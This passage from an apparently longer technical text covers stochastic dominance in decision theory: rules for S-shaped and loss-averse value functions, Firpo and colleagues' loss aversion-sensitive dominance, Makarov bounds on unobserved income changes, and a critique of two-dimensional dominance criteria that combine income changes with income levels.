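Brooks, Peters and Zank (2011) got less favourable results in an experiment with real stakes, reported in *Risk Behaviour for Gain, Loss and Mixed Prospects*. They gave 90 people 95 choices, each between a prospect and a more spread-out version with the same mean. Decision weights influenced choices among gains and among losses, as prospect theory predicts. But they found no loss aversion in choices between prospects that mixed gains with losses, except where one option was a sure amount. They also describe a 2006 study by Guido Baltussen, Thierry Post and Pim van Vliet, who took one of the Levys' choices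 and added a prospect that matched one option's gains but had riskier losses. With the gains held fixed, attitudes to the losses did not always fit prospect theory.

This is a problem for all the rules in this section, since each treats a prospect's gains and losses separately before combining them. If the gains in a prospect change how people feel about its losses, then we can learn little about mixed prospects from those with only gains or only losses, which was the Levys' original complaint.

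### When prospect theory still respects second-order dominance

Nothing in the formula of cumulative prospect theory forces people to have an S-shaped v or inverse-S weights. Schmidt and Zank (2008), in *Risk Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, asked what shapes a person must have in order to accept every ranking by second-order dominance. As Brooks and colleagues summarise the answer,

- v must be concave for gains and, separately, concave for losses;
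- the weighting function must be convex for gains and concave for losses;
- the slopes of v on either side of zero must satisfy a further condition that involves the slopes of the weighting functions.

A weighting function makes people more cautious if it is concave for losses or convex for gains. The concave function is steepest near a probability of zero, so it puts extra weight on the worst outcomes, while the convex function is flattest there and puts less weight on the best outcomes.

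The condition at zero covers a change that adds a little to a small gain and takes the same expected amount from a small loss. A person dislikes this change only if v is steep enough just below zero, relative to just above it, to outweigh any extra weight on the gain. Schmidt and Zank derive an index of loss aversion from this relationship. For a person to avoid every increase in risk when the weighting functions are continuous, v must be concave throughout, including at zero. If the weighting functions jump, for example because the person gives certainty a special weight, the person can still avoid every increase in risk when v is slightly steeper above zero than below it.

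The typical person in the 1992 data violates second-order dominance for several reasons. Their v is convex for losses, and their weighting function for gains is concave at small probabilities, so they violate it even when nothing can be lost. For instance, the 1992 formula gives a 1% chance of $100 a value of 3.2 and a sure $1 a value of 1. Both pay $1 on average, so every risk averter would take the sure dollar.

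### The rules applied to stock returns

Oliver Linton, Esfandiar Maasoumi and Yoon-Jae Whang (2005) proposed a statistical test for the S-shaped rule that suits financial data, in which returns are related over time and across assets. Such a test can establish whether one investment dominates another for all investors with S-shaped value functions, but not whether investors actually have value functions of that shape.

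Xu and Liesiö (2026), in *Optimization models for cumulative prospect theory under incomplete preference information*, asked whether an investor with an S-shaped value function could be content with holding the whole American stock market. They divided the years 1927 to 2021 into 93 overlapping three-year periods, took the return on Treasury bills as the reference point, and searched for mixtures of 49 industries that dominated the market. They found one in every period. The best had an average return 1.95 percentage points above the market's. Allowing for probability weighting with Baucells and Heukamp's weighted rule reduced this advantage only slightly, to 1.71 points for c = 0.1 and 1.67 for c = 0.25.

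We can't infer much about the shape of anyone's value function from these results, because each mixture was chosen with hindsight from 49 industries and only 36 months of returns. An investor who held the market at the time could not have known which industries would do well. Researchers still use both shapes. *Portfolio Analysis Based on Markowitz Stochastic Dominance Criteria* (2025) studies portfolios for investors with the reverse S, while *Estimating prospect theory's decision weights with stochastic dominance* assumes the S shape and uses people's choices to find which decision weights are compatible with every function of that shape.

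## Dominance for every loss-averse value function

The rules for S-shaped value functions depend on how sensitivity changes as gains and losses grow. In *Loss Aversion and the Welfare Ranking of Policy Interventions* (2020; final version in the *Journal of Econometrics*, 2025), Firpo, Galvao and colleagues made no assumption about this. They assumed only that people prefer more to less and are loss-averse by the slope definition. They called the resulting rule loss aversion-sensitive dominance, or LASD. Baucells and Heukamp had already derived rules from loss aversion in 2006, but for people who also weight probabilities.

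They wanted to compare public policies, so F(x) is the share of people whose income changes by x or less under a policy, with losses counted as negative changes. A planner assigns a value v to each person's gain or loss and averages these values over the population. The planner may choose a loss-averse v because the people are loss-averse or because the planner believes losses matter more. In both cases, F(x) is a share of people, so the planner doesn't need probability weights. The same mathematics applies to gambles.

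### The condition

The class contains every value function v with these properties:

- v(0) = 0, and v is never positive for losses or negative for gains;
- v never falls as outcomes improve;
- v′(−x) ≥ v′(x) for every x above zero.

A dominates B for the whole class exactly when, for every x ≥ 0,

F_B(−x) − F_A(−x) ≥ max{0, F_A(x) − F_B(x)}.

The left side is A's advantage in losses, meaning how much less likely A is than B to bring a loss of x or more. F_A(x) − F_B(x) is A's disadvantage in gains, meaning how much less likely A is than B to bring a gain of more than x. A must therefore never be more likely than B to bring a loss of x or more, for any x. If A is less likely than B to bring a gain of more than x, its advantage in losses must be at least as large as its disadvantage in gains.

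(When a prospect has only a few separate outcomes, the inequality can fail at the exact size of an outcome, although the ranking holds. Single points make no difference to anyone's average value. The examples below avoid the problem by comparing the chances of losing more than x and of gaining more than x.)

An advantage in losses can thus offset an equal disadvantage in gains. Suppose A gives a 20% chance of losing $10 and a 30% chance of winning $10, while B gives a 40% chance of losing $10 and a 50% chance of winning $10. Both otherwise pay nothing. A is 20 percentage points less likely to lose and 20 points less likely to win, so A dominates B.

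No finite advantage in gains can make up for worse losses for everyone in the class, because λ has no upper limit. Suppose C gives a 30% chance of losing $10 and a 60% chance of winning $10. Compared with A, C adds 30 percentage points to the chance of winning and only 10 to the chance of losing, and its average payoff is $3 instead of $1. C still doesn't dominate A, because someone who values gains and losses in proportion to their size, with a λ above 3, prefers A.

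### The proof

The proof starts by integrating by parts separately for gains and losses, as in the proof for cumulative prospect theory. Since v(0) = 0, the value of a prospect with distribution function F is

V = ∫ v′(x) [1 − F(x)] dx − ∫ v′(−x) F(−x) dx,

where both integrals run over positive x. Write ℓ(x) for A's advantage in losses, F_B(−x) − F_A(−x), and g(x) for its disadvantage in gains, F_A(x) − F_B(x). Subtracting B's value from A's gives

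V(A) − V(B) = ∫ v′(−x) ℓ(x) dx − ∫ v′(x) g(x) dx.

Loss aversion compares the slope at −x with the slope at x, so we want both slopes to appear together. Adding and subtracting v′(x)ℓ(x) does this:

V(A) − V(B) = ∫ [v′(−x) − v′(x)] ℓ(x) dx + ∫ v′(x) [ℓ(x) − g(x)] dx.

The first square bracket is never negative because v is loss-averse, and v′(x) is never negative because v never falls. The theorem's condition is that ℓ(x) is at least zero and at least g(x) for every x. Under that condition, both integrals are zero or more, so A is at least as good as B.

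To show that the condition is no stricter than necessary, Firpo and colleagues use two extreme value functions. Take any range of amounts from a to b. One person cares only about losses, and only about the dollars lost between the a-th and the b-th. This person values A above B by the total of ℓ(x) over the range, and so prefers B if ℓ is negative there. Another person cares about the dollars between a and b in both gains and losses, and weighs the two equally. For this person the difference is the total of ℓ(x) − g(x), so they prefer B if g is larger than ℓ there. Both people are loss-averse in the weak sense that the definition allows. (Their value functions have corners, but rounding these off slightly would not change either preference.)

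The same two conditions can be written in terms of net chances. First, A must be no more likely than B to lose x or more. Second, A's chance of gaining more than x minus its chance of losing x or more must be at least as large as the same difference for B.

### Why the rule makes no use of a λ near 2

A sure zero dominates a bet when, for every amount x, the bet is at least as likely to lose more than x as to win more than x. The table applies this test to a few bets, and its last column gives each bet's value to someone whose v is linear on each side of zero and whose λ is 2.

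| Bet | Average payoff | Does a sure zero dominate it? | Value with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% −$10, 50% +$10 | $0 | Yes | −5 |
| 50% −$11, 50% +$10 | −$0.50 | Yes | −6 |
| 50% −$10, 50% +$11 | $0.50 | No | −4.5 |
| 40% −$10, 60% +$10 | $2 | No | −2 |
| 99% −$10, 1% +$11 | −$9.79 | No | −19.7 |

First-order dominance cannot rank any of these bets against a sure zero, because each can produce either a gain or a loss. LASD ranks an even chance of winning or losing $10 below the sure zero. It no longer does so if the possible win rises to $11, because the bet then has a 50% chance of winning more than $10 and no chance of losing more than $10.

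Someone who values every dollar equally, whether gained or lost, takes the improved bet because it is worth 50 cents to them. Their λ is 1, the lowest value the class allows.

The last bet in the table is terrible, and the person with a λ of 1 refuses it. But the class also includes a person who doesn't care about gains or losses of up to $10. The likely loss doesn't matter to this person but the unlikely gain does, so they take the bet. Such a person is as implausible as the one in Leshno and Levy's example who has no use for more than a dollar.

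The person with λ = 2, which is close to the pooled average that Brown and colleagues found, refuses all five bets. We could try to use that estimate by requiring v to be at least twice as steep at every loss as at a gain of the same size. The proof still works if we replace ℓ(x) − g(x) with 2ℓ(x) − g(x), so each point of advantage in losses would offset two points of disadvantage in gains. A sure zero would then dominate the bet with a 60% chance of winning, because its 40-point advantage in losses would be enough to offset its 60-point disadvantage in gains.

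The stricter rule would still not rank the even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, because someone who doesn't notice changes of up to $10 can have any λ. An S-shaped v rules this person out, since it is steepest near zero. With the S shape but a minimum λ of only 1, the rule would rank the terrible bet below a sure zero, but it would not rank the $11 bet. Ranking that bet takes both the S shape and a higher minimum λ. If v is concave for gains, $11 is worth at most 1.1 times as much as $10, so any minimum λ of 1.1 or more is enough.

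LASD omits these rankings because it also covers loss-averse people whose λ is below 2 or whose value function is not S-shaped.

Probability weighting can also overturn a ranking when the rule is applied to one person's gambles. A sure zero dominates a bet with a 1% chance of winning $10, a 1% chance of losing $10 and a 98% chance of nothing. With the 1992 weights, the gain has a weight of 0.055 and the loss 0.040. Someone with a linear v and a λ of 1.31, the lowest of the pooled averages, therefore takes the bet.

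### Between first- and second-order dominance

If v is concave and never falls, its slope at −x is at least its slope at x. Every risk averter's value function therefore belongs to the class, once we subtract a constant to make v(0) zero, so if A dominates B under LASD, A also second-order dominates B. If A first-order dominates B, A also dominates B under LASD, because everyone whose value function is in the class prefers more to less. LASD also implies Fishburn's rule with a target of zero and α = 1, because that rule covers only the straight-line functions in the class.

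LASD never ranks a pair that second-order dominance leaves unranked, provided that both rules compare gains and losses. Its advantage is that its rankings also hold for people who gamble to avoid losses. Its drawback is that it fails to rank some pairs that second-order dominance ranks. For example, a bet with a one-third chance of losing $20 and a two-thirds chance of winning $10 has an average payoff of zero, so every risk averter refuses it. But someone who cares only about the first $10 of any gain or loss treats the $20 loss as a $10 loss, and accepts. LASD therefore cannot rank this bet against a sure zero.

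When both prospects contain only gains, A has no advantage in losses to offset a disadvantage in gains, so the rule is the same as first-order dominance. This is also true when both prospects contain only losses. LASD therefore cannot rank a sure loss of $50 against an even chance of losing $100 or nothing, a choice on which risk averters and people with S-shaped value functions disagree.

### Prospects with the same average

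A prospect that dominates under LASD must have at least as high a mean, because v(x) = x is in the class. First-order dominance also requires this but, unlike LASD, it can never rank two different prospects with equal means.

When v(x) = x, the formula in the proof gives the difference in value as the total of ℓ(x) − g(x). If the means are equal, this total is zero. Dominance requires that ℓ(x) − g(x) never be negative, so it must always be zero. For every x, A must therefore reduce the chance of losing more than x by as much as it reduces the chance of winning more than x. So among bets with a mean of zero, a sure zero dominates only the symmetric ones.

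Firpo and colleagues illustrate this with outcomes spread evenly over two bands, one from a gain of y to a gain of y + 1 and the other from a loss of y to a loss of y + 1. The mean is always zero. Moving both bands outwards raises the gains and the losses equally, and the rate at which the average value changes with y is

½ ∫ [v′(z) − v′(−z)] dz, over z from y to y + 1.

This is never positive for a loss-averse v, so the prospect whose bands are closer to zero dominates. The same holds for a single block, so an outcome spread evenly between −$10 and $10 dominates one spread evenly between −$20 and $20. For any given size, the narrower prospect lowers the chance of a larger gain and the chance of a larger loss by the same amount.

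### Comparing a policy with no change

If policy B changes nobody's income, policy A dominates it only if nobody loses under A. This is because the class includes people who care only about losses, and they prefer no change to any policy under which someone loses. For example, a policy that gave $10,000 to everyone in a country except one person, who lost a dollar, would not dominate doing nothing. A policy with no losers also first-order dominates no change, so the two rules agree in this case.

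LASD and first-order dominance are sure to agree only on whether a policy dominates the status quo, not on the reverse. The status quo can dominate a policy under LASD without dominating it at first order, just as a sure zero dominates an even chance of winning or losing $10 under LASD but not at first order. The status quo does not dominate the policy that costs one person a dollar, even under LASD, and since that policy does not dominate the status quo, LASD leaves the two unranked.

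Rankings of gains and losses can also differ from rankings of final incomes. Firpo and colleagues imagine four equally common incomes of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a policy that changes them to 3, 2, 0 and 1. The distribution of incomes stays the same, so a planner who looks only at final incomes is indifferent. But the changes are +3, +1, −2 and −2. With v(x) = x³, their average value is 3, so the policy is better than no change. With the cube root of x, which is negative for losses, the average is about −0.02, so the policy is slightly worse. Both functions give equal weight to gains and losses of the same size, so they just qualify as loss-averse. Because they disagree, LASD cannot rank the two options.

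Suppose instead that the people with incomes 0 and 1 swap incomes, and so do the people with 2 and 3. The final distribution is again unchanged, but now half the people gain 1 and half lose 1, so leaving incomes alone dominates the swaps. It also dominates any other policy that only makes people swap incomes in pairs, since each swap creates a gain and a loss of equal size.

### When nobody can observe the gains and losses

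To apply LASD, researchers need the distribution of gains and losses, which is often harder to find than the distribution of incomes. A person's gain from a policy is their income with the policy minus their income without it, but only one of these incomes exists. If a survey records the same households before and after a policy, researchers can use the change in their incomes, though this includes the effects of everything else that happened to them in the meantime.

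A randomised experiment doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half the control group has $10,000 and half has $20,000, while half of those under the policy have $11,000 and half have $21,000. Everyone may have gained $1,000. But the policy may instead have moved the people who would have had $10,000 up to $21,000 and those who would have had $20,000 down to $11,000, in which case half the people lost $9,000 each. The data fit both possibilities equally well.

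Researchers can choose between the stories by assuming rank invariance, that is, that each person has the same position in the income distribution with and without the policy. Under this assumption, everyone in the example gains $1,000. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) uses it to estimate how a compulsory payment plan would affect individual borrowers, and finds that about 90% would benefit on one of its measures. Firpo and colleagues regard the assumption as very strong. It is especially awkward for a rule about losses, because it excludes the changes in rank that can leave some people worse off when the overall distribution improves.

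### Makarov bounds

Without rank invariance, the two income distributions still put bounds on how many people lost. Suppose 70% of people have at most $15,000 under the policy, but only 40% would have had at most $18,000 without it. Even if all of that 40% are at or below $15,000 under the policy, another 30% must have fallen there from above $18,000. Therefore, at least 30% of people lost more than $3,000.

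Makarov bounds apply this reasoning to every possible pair of income levels and keep the tightest result. Let G_0 be the distribution function of income without the policy and G_A the one with it. The share of people whose income changes by x or less then lies between

L_A(x) = the largest value of G_A(u) − G_0(u − x), and

U_A(x) = the smallest value of 1 + G_A(u) − G_0(u − x),

where u can be any income. In the example above, u is $15,000 and x is −$3,000. For the policy that leaves people with $11,000 or $21,000, the bounds on the share who lose more than $5,000 are zero and one half, which are the shares in the two stories.

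The bounds can't be made tighter for any single x, because each can be reached by some way of matching people's two incomes. Makarov and Rüschendorf solved the mathematical problem in 1982. According to *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), Heckman, Smith and Clements later linked it to differences in how a treatment affects individuals, and researchers have since used the bounds to estimate what share of people a treatment harms.

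### One exact condition becomes two

Firpo and colleagues put the bounds into their theorem in place of the unknown distributions. A dominates B for certain if, for every x ≥ 0,

L_B(−x) − U_A(−x) ≥ max{0, U_A(x) − L_B(x)}.

This takes the worst case for A and the best case for B. If A still comes out ahead, it dominates however people's incomes are matched. Reversing the cases gives a condition that must hold whenever A dominates:

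U_B(−x) − L_A(−x) ≥ L_A(x) − U_B(x).

If this fails for any x, A does not dominate. The original theorem also requires A to have no disadvantage in losses, so U_B(−x) must be at least L_A(−x). Firpo and colleagues leave this requirement out of the 2020 statement, although it can rule out dominance when their condition doesn't. For example, if the bounds imply that some people lose under A and nobody loses under B, A cannot dominate B.

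Between the two conditions is a gap in which the data cannot settle the matter, and it can be very wide. When B is no change, A certainly dominates if U_A(−x) is zero for every loss, and cannot dominate if L_A(−x) is above zero for any loss. Substituting the formulas for the bounds turns both statements into conditions on incomes:

- For dominance to be certain, the poorest person under the policy must have at least as much as the richest person without it.
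- For dominance to be possible, the distribution of income under the policy must first-order dominate the distribution without it.

Hardly any real policy could meet the requirement for certainty. The example policy meets only the requirement for possibility, because the poorest people have $11,000 with the policy and the richest have $20,000 without it.

The conditions may also be stricter or looser than they need to be. The matching of incomes that produces the worst case at one size of loss may differ from the one that does so at another, so there may be no single matching as bad as the bounds imply. A later version of *Loss aversion and the welfare ranking of policy interventions* leaves open whether some other feature of the data could replace the two conditions with one exact condition. The distributions of income under each policy cannot be enough on their own. In the example, the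 same two distributions fit both a policy that dominates making no change and a policy that takes $9,000 from half the population. An exact test would therefore need some evidence of how each person's income with the policy relates to their income without it.

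## Dominance over income changes and income levels together

Suppose four people have incomes of $10,000, $10,000, $50,000 and $50,000. Policy A costs the two poor people $3,000 each and the two rich people $1,000 each. Policy B costs the poor $2,000 each and the rich $4,000 each. Ignoring who bears them, the losses are $1,000, $1,000, $3,000 and $3,000 under A, and $2,000, $2,000, $4,000 and $4,000 under B. Policy A first-order dominates Policy B, so every loss-averse value function for income changes ranks A at least as high as B. Yet both poor people are worse off under A than under B, and A looks better only because the rich lose less.

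A planner who compared final incomes would see that the poorest people have $7,000 under A and $8,000 under B. But final incomes don't show who gained and who lost, as Firpo and colleagues showed with their example of people swapping incomes. Kobus and colleagues therefore rank policies by income changes and final incomes together. Each person has an income change x and a final income z. A value function v(x, z) assigns a value to each pair, and the planner averages these values over the population.

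### When the losers are also the poor

It isn't enough to compare the changes and then, separately, the incomes. Take two towns of four people:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Two people who now have $10,000 | gained $1,000 each | lost $1,000 each |
| Two people who now have $50,000 | lost $1,000 each | gained $1,000 each |

Both towns have the same distribution of income changes and the same distribution of income levels. They differ only in who had the losses. Most people would probably say town B is worse off, because the people who lost income there are also the poor.

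Economists call this preference "association aversion". It means that an extra dollar of gain, or a dollar less of loss, is worth no more to a richer person than to a poorer one. In symbols, v_xz ≤ 0, where v_x is the derivative of v with respect to the income change x, and v_xz is the derivative of v_x with respect to the income level z.

To tell whether one distribution is better for everyone with this preference, we need the joint distribution function F(x, z), the share of people whose change is x or less *and* whose income is z or less. F(−1,000, 10,000) is zero in town A, where nobody has both a loss and an income of $10,000, and one half in town B. The towns have the same F at the other three combinations of change and income.

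Two pairs of economists, Hadar and Russell and Levy and Paroush, published the dominance conditions for two dimensions in 1974. As Perez (2018), in *Modularity Classes and Boundary Effects in Multivariate Stochastic Dominance*, presents them, A is at least as good as B for everyone who is association-averse and prefers more of both things if

F_A(x, z) ≤ F_B(x, z) for every x and z.

The proof again uses integration by parts, once in each dimension. Write F(x) for the distribution function of changes alone, G(z) for that of incomes alone, and x̄ and z̄ for the largest possible change and income. The average value is then

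v(x̄, z̄) − ∫ v_x(x, z̄) F(x) dx − ∫ v_z(x̄, z) G(z) dz + ∫∫ v_xz(x, z) F(x, z) dz dx.

The slopes v_x and v_z are never negative and v_xz is never positive, so lowering any of the three distribution functions cannot reduce the average. The joint condition is enough to order all three. No income exceeds z̄, so F(x, z) approaches F(x) as z rises to z̄, and it likewise approaches G(z) as x rises to x̄. Perez uses these limits to derive ordinary first-order dominance in each dimension from the joint condition.

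The condition does not cover people who like association, and they would choose town B. This preference can make sense when income changes and income levels are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. For these people, Perez's version requires first-order dominance in each dimension and K_A(x, z) ≤ K_B(x, z), where K is the share of people whose change is x or less *or* whose income is z or less. Equivalently, the share of people above both x and z must be at least as large in A as in B.

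Atkinson and Bourguignon (1982), in *The Comparison of Multi-Dimensioned Distributions of Economic Status*, applied these results from portfolio theory to inequality. A typical pair of attributes is income and life expectancy. *Bidimensional Inequalities with an Ordinal Variable* later studied the ethical basis of their first criterion when one of the two attributes can only be ranked. Muller and Trannoy (2012), in *Multidimensional inequality comparisons*, treat the two attributes differently from each other by assuming that one can compensate for a lack of the other. Income changes and income levels also need different treatment, because only changes have a natural zero that separates gains from losses.

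There is another peculiarity. A person's starting income is their final income minus the change, so the two towns must have started from different incomes. In town A they were $9,000 and $51,000, and in town B $11,000 and $49,000. This is true of any comparison that turns on association alone. The variances obey

Var(start) = Var(final) + Var(change) − 2 Cov(change, final).

If two policies begin with the same incomes and produce the same distribution of changes and the same distribution of final incomes, the covariance between change and final income must also be the same. The total of F_A(x, z) − F_B(x, z) over all x and z equals the difference in covariance, which is then zero, so F_A cannot be lower than F_B in some places without being higher in others. When two policies apply to the same population, association aversion can therefore affect this ranking only if the policies also differ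 in their distribution of changes or of final incomes.

### Six criteria

Kobus and colleagues propose three sets of assumptions about v, each with an association-averse and an association-loving version, for a total of six criteria. All six assume that v never falls as the change improves or as income rises.

| Pair | Attitude to changes | Attitude to incomes | Check on changes | Check on incomes | Joint check |
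|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASBD | loss-averse | more is better | LASD | first-order dominance | F, or K |
| IASD | S-shaped | more is better, inequality is bad | S-shaped rule | second-order dominance | H, or L |
| LIASD | loss-averse | more is better, inequality is bad | LASD | second-order dominance | H, or L |

For A to dominate B under a criterion, A must pass all three checks in that criterion's row. In the last column, the first function is for association-averse planners and the second is for association-loving planners, whose criteria have a 2 after the name. A's value of the function for that type of planner must be no higher than B's at every x and z.

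The LASD check is the one-dimensional condition of Firpo and colleagues, and the S-shaped rule is Levy and Wiener's.

H(x, z) is the volume under the joint distribution function up to x and z. It equals the population average of the product of two shortfalls, how far a person's income change is below x and how far their income is below z, with each counted as zero if there is no shortfall. Only people below both thresholds add to H, and those far below both add the most. L is the corresponding volume under K.

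The second pair does not assume loss aversion. Because its v is S-shaped, a planner who uses it would rather have one of two people with the same income lose $2,000 than have both lose $1,000, even though the planner also wants final incomes to be more equal.

### Cross-prudence and cross-temperance

The second and third pairs require assumptions about third and fourth derivatives, which are hard to judge directly. Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006) showed that the signs of these derivatives are equivalent to preferences between simple lotteries, which makes the assumptions easier to judge.

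Cross-prudence is a preference for keeping two bad things apart when one is a risk and the other is a reduction. Someone who is cross-prudent about money and health would rather face a financial risk when healthy than when ill. For a planner, inequality takes the place of risk. Suppose two groups have the same size and income, but one has gained from a policy and the other has lost. If incomes are to become more unequal within one group, with its average unchanged, a cross-prudent planner would prefer this to happen in the group that gained (v_xzz ≥ 0). If the income *changes* are instead to become more unequal within one of two groups, the planner would prefer this to happen in the richer group (v_xxz ≥ 0).

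The second of these assumptions also makes association aversion, a planner's concern about the link between low income and bad changes, strongest for those who lost the most. This is because v_xz is negative and rises towards zero as x improves, a property Kobus and colleagues call decreasing submodularity.

Suppose there are two identical groups and two sources of inequality, one that spreads out income changes and one that spreads out income levels. A cross-temperate planner would rather have each group face one of them than have one group face both (v_xxzz ≤ 0). The planner therefore cares more about equalizing incomes in a group where changes are already unequal.

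The association-loving versions reverse all of these signs. This follows from the mathematics, but it is hard to think of a planner who wants losers to be rich rather than poor in one version of the rule and also wants the inequalities kept together in the other. Anyone who uses the second or third pair has to accept all of the sign assumptions, because the checks on H and L depend on them.

### The loss-aversion check has nothing to do

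Kobus and colleagues state that A dominates B for everyone in the first association-averse class exactly when A passes the LASD check on changes, the first-order check on incomes, and the joint check F_A(x, z) ≤ F_B(x, z). These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary.

The problem arises in the limit that Perez uses, as z rises to the highest income. There the joint check becomes F_A(x) ≤ F_B(x), which is first-order dominance in changes. The theorem does not apply the joint check at the highest income itself, but the inequality still holds there because it holds at every income just below and both sides change smoothly. So any policy that passes the joint check also first-order dominates on changes, and therefore passes the LASD check. The check on incomes is also redundant. This leaves only the 1974 condition, which was already sufficient for planners who are not loss-averse.

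The joint check rules out offsetting a disadvantage in gains with an advantage in losses, which LASD was meant to allow. The association-loving version has the same problem at the other end of the income scale, because K(x, z) equals F(x) when z is zero.

Every planner in the class ranks the following two distributions the same way, although the joint check fails. Changes are spread evenly between −$1 and $1 under A, and between −$10 and $10 under B. Final incomes have the same distribution under both and are independent of the changes, so the planner's average value is the average of u(x), where u(x) is v(x, z) averaged over incomes. If v is loss-averse in x at every income, so is u, and everyone with a loss-averse value function likes A, the narrower spread, at least as much as B.

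Now take x = $1 and let z be the median income. Under A everyone's change is at most $1, so F_A(x, z) is 0.5. Under B only 55% of changes are that low, so F_B(x, z) is 0.275. The joint check requires F_A to be no larger, and it is nearly twice as large. (If the two distributions have to cover the same range of changes, we can mix 1% of B into A, and the result still holds.)

The same thing happens with Firpo and colleagues' swaps, where both populations start from the same incomes and a planner could therefore face the choice. Four people have incomes of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Policy A leaves them alone, while policy B swaps the incomes of the first two people and of the last two. In each swap, one person loses 1 and the other gains 1, and the person who gains ends up with the higher income. Loss aversion means that a gain of 1 is worth no more than avoiding a loss of 1 at the same income, and association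 aversion means that the gain is worth no more at a higher income than at a lower one. Every planner in the class therefore likes A at least as much as B. Yet the share of people with a change of at most zero and an income of at most 1 is one half under A and only a quarter under B, so A fails the joint check.

The mistake is in the part of the proof meant to show that the joint check is necessary. Kobus and colleagues suppose that A fails the check somewhere among the gains, and construct a value function for a planner who should prefer B. The function has to be loss-averse, so they make it very steep for losses. But this steepness also magnifies any advantage A has in losses, and the contradiction works only if that advantage is zero. In both examples A has fewer or smaller losses, so the steep slope makes the planner prefer A.

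### A rule about signs

The definition of the value functions also has a problem. Kobus and colleagues require v(−x, z) ≤ 0 ≤ v(x, z) for every positive x and every income z, so the value of a loss is never positive and the value of a gain is never negative. Letting x shrink to zero gives v(0, z) = 0 at every income.

In one dimension, setting v(0) = 0 only fixes the zero point of the scale, but in two dimensions it implies that a person whose income did not change is equally well off with $10,000 or $10 million. The paper's corollary considers a value function of the form v₁(x) + v₂(z), from earlier work by Kőszegi and Rabin. Under the rule about signs, v₁(0) + v₂(z) must be zero for every z, so v₂ has to be constant. The definition therefore excludes the functions the corollary covers, except those in which income level does not matter.

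Association aversion extends this problem to people who gained. Extra income is worth nothing for people with no change in income. Under association aversion, it can't be worth more than that for people who gained, and it can't be worth less because v never falls as income rises. Income can therefore matter only for people who lost. (In the association-loving classes, it can matter only for people who gained.) If nobody loses under either of two policies, every association-averse planner who satisfies the definition ignores final incomes, so even the check on incomes is unnecessary.

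This is almost certainly not what Kobus and colleagues meant, given how much they say about equality of incomes. Dropping the rule about signs and keeping the other assumptions fixes the problem. The proofs that the checks are sufficient still work, because the extra term is the same for both policies and cancels. The version revised on 16 October 2025 still has both the rule and the overly strict theorem.

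### An exact condition

Once we drop the rule about signs, we can also find a condition that is neither too strict nor too loose. A dominates B for every association-averse and loss-averse planner exactly when G_A(z) ≤ G_B(z) for every income z and, for every x ≥ 0 and every pair of incomes s ≤ t,

F_B(−x, t) − F_A(−x, t) ≥ max{0, F_A(x, s) − F_B(x, s)}.

This condition looks like the LASD condition with incomes added, and reduces to it when s and t are both the highest income. An advantage in losses can offset a disadvantage in gains, but only if the prevented losses are among people who are poor enough.

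To derive it, imagine giving everyone the largest possible change, x̄, and then taking away each dollar by which their actual change falls short. The dollar at x is missing for everyone whose change is x or less, and for a person with income z it is worth v_x(x, z). The average value of a policy is therefore

the average of v(x̄, z) − ∫ (the average of v_x(x, z), counting only people whose change is x or less) dx.

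The first part depends only on incomes. Since v(x̄, z) can be any non-decreasing function of z, it gives the first-order condition on incomes.

The second part deals with the dollar at −x and the dollar at x together. If we draw the value of each dollar as a curve over income, neither curve ever rises, because of association aversion, and the curve for −x is never below the curve for x, because of loss aversion. We then cut the area under the curves into thin horizontal layers. In each layer, the dollar at −x counts equally for everyone with an income up to some t and for nobody above it. The dollar at x likewise counts equally for everyone up to some s, which is never above t because the curve for x is never above the curve for −x. In some layers the dollar at x may not count at all.

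A layer costs policy A the amount F_A(−x, t) + F_A(x, s), or only F_A(−x, t) if the dollar at x doesn't count. A is at least as good in every layer if neither amount is larger than it is for B, and these are the two inequalities in the condition. If one of them fails over some range, a planner whose value function consists of just those layers prefers B. (Such a function has corners, but as in the one-dimensional proof we can round them off.)

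Both counterexamples pass the test. With changes of up to $1 or $10, A's advantage in losses of more than x equals its disadvantage in gains of more than x. The advantage remains at least as large after it is multiplied by the share of people with incomes up to t and the disadvantage by the share with incomes up to s, because s is at most t and the second share is therefore no larger. With the swaps, for x between 0 and 1, A's advantage in losses is ¼ when t is below 2 and ½ when t is 2 or more. Its disadvantage in gains is zero when s is below 1, ¼ when s is at least 1 but below 3, and ½ when s is 3. The disadvantage is therefore never larger than the advantage when s is at most t.

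Allowing s and t to differ makes the condition harder to check. An analyst has to search over three numbers instead of two, and with a small sample some combinations of loss and income will contain very few people.

### The other two pairs

The second pair has the same kind of defect. Suppose the changes under two policies are the two earlier bets that only lose. The narrow one loses $40 or $60 at even odds, and the wide one loses nothing or $100. Incomes are again independent of the changes and have the same distribution under both policies. Everyone with an S-shaped value function likes the wide bet at least as much, but it fails the joint check. Because incomes and changes are independent, H(x, z) is now the average shortfall of changes below x multiplied by the average shortfall of incomes below z. At x = −$60, the average shortfall of changes is $20 for the wide bet and zero for the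 narrow one. The wide bet fails the check on L for the same reason. In this case the joint check amounts to second-order dominance in changes, so it brings back the risk aversion that the S shape was meant to avoid.

The theorems for the third pair are correct once the rule about signs is removed, because of decreasing submodularity. In the association-averse version, we can split v_x(x, z) into its value at the highest income, which depends only on x, and an extra amount for people with lower incomes. Association aversion is at least as strong at a loss of x as at a gain of x, so this extra amount is at least as large for the loss, which makes it loss-averse on its own. We can therefore choose the two parts independently, and each of the three checks is necessary for its own part of v. In the first class, however, a planner may be more averse to association among gains than among losses,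 and then something else has to make the slope for losses steep enough.

This is also why the first counterexample is not a problem here. When incomes are independent, the check on H again reduces to second-order dominance in changes, which LASD already implies.

So the third pair, which Kobus and colleagues consider their most interesting, is also the soundest. The first and second still provide valid rankings when a policy passes all the checks. But when a policy fails the joint check, we can't conclude that at least one planner in the class would disagree with the ranking.

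### Gains and losses from several sources

Planners with the additive function v₁(x) + v₂(z) are indifferent between the two towns because they value changes and incomes separately, without considering which person has which combination. Individuals with several sources of income can ignore association in a similar way. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study people who divide their sources of income into brackets, such as salary and investments. These people find the certainty equivalent of each bracket's total and then add them up.

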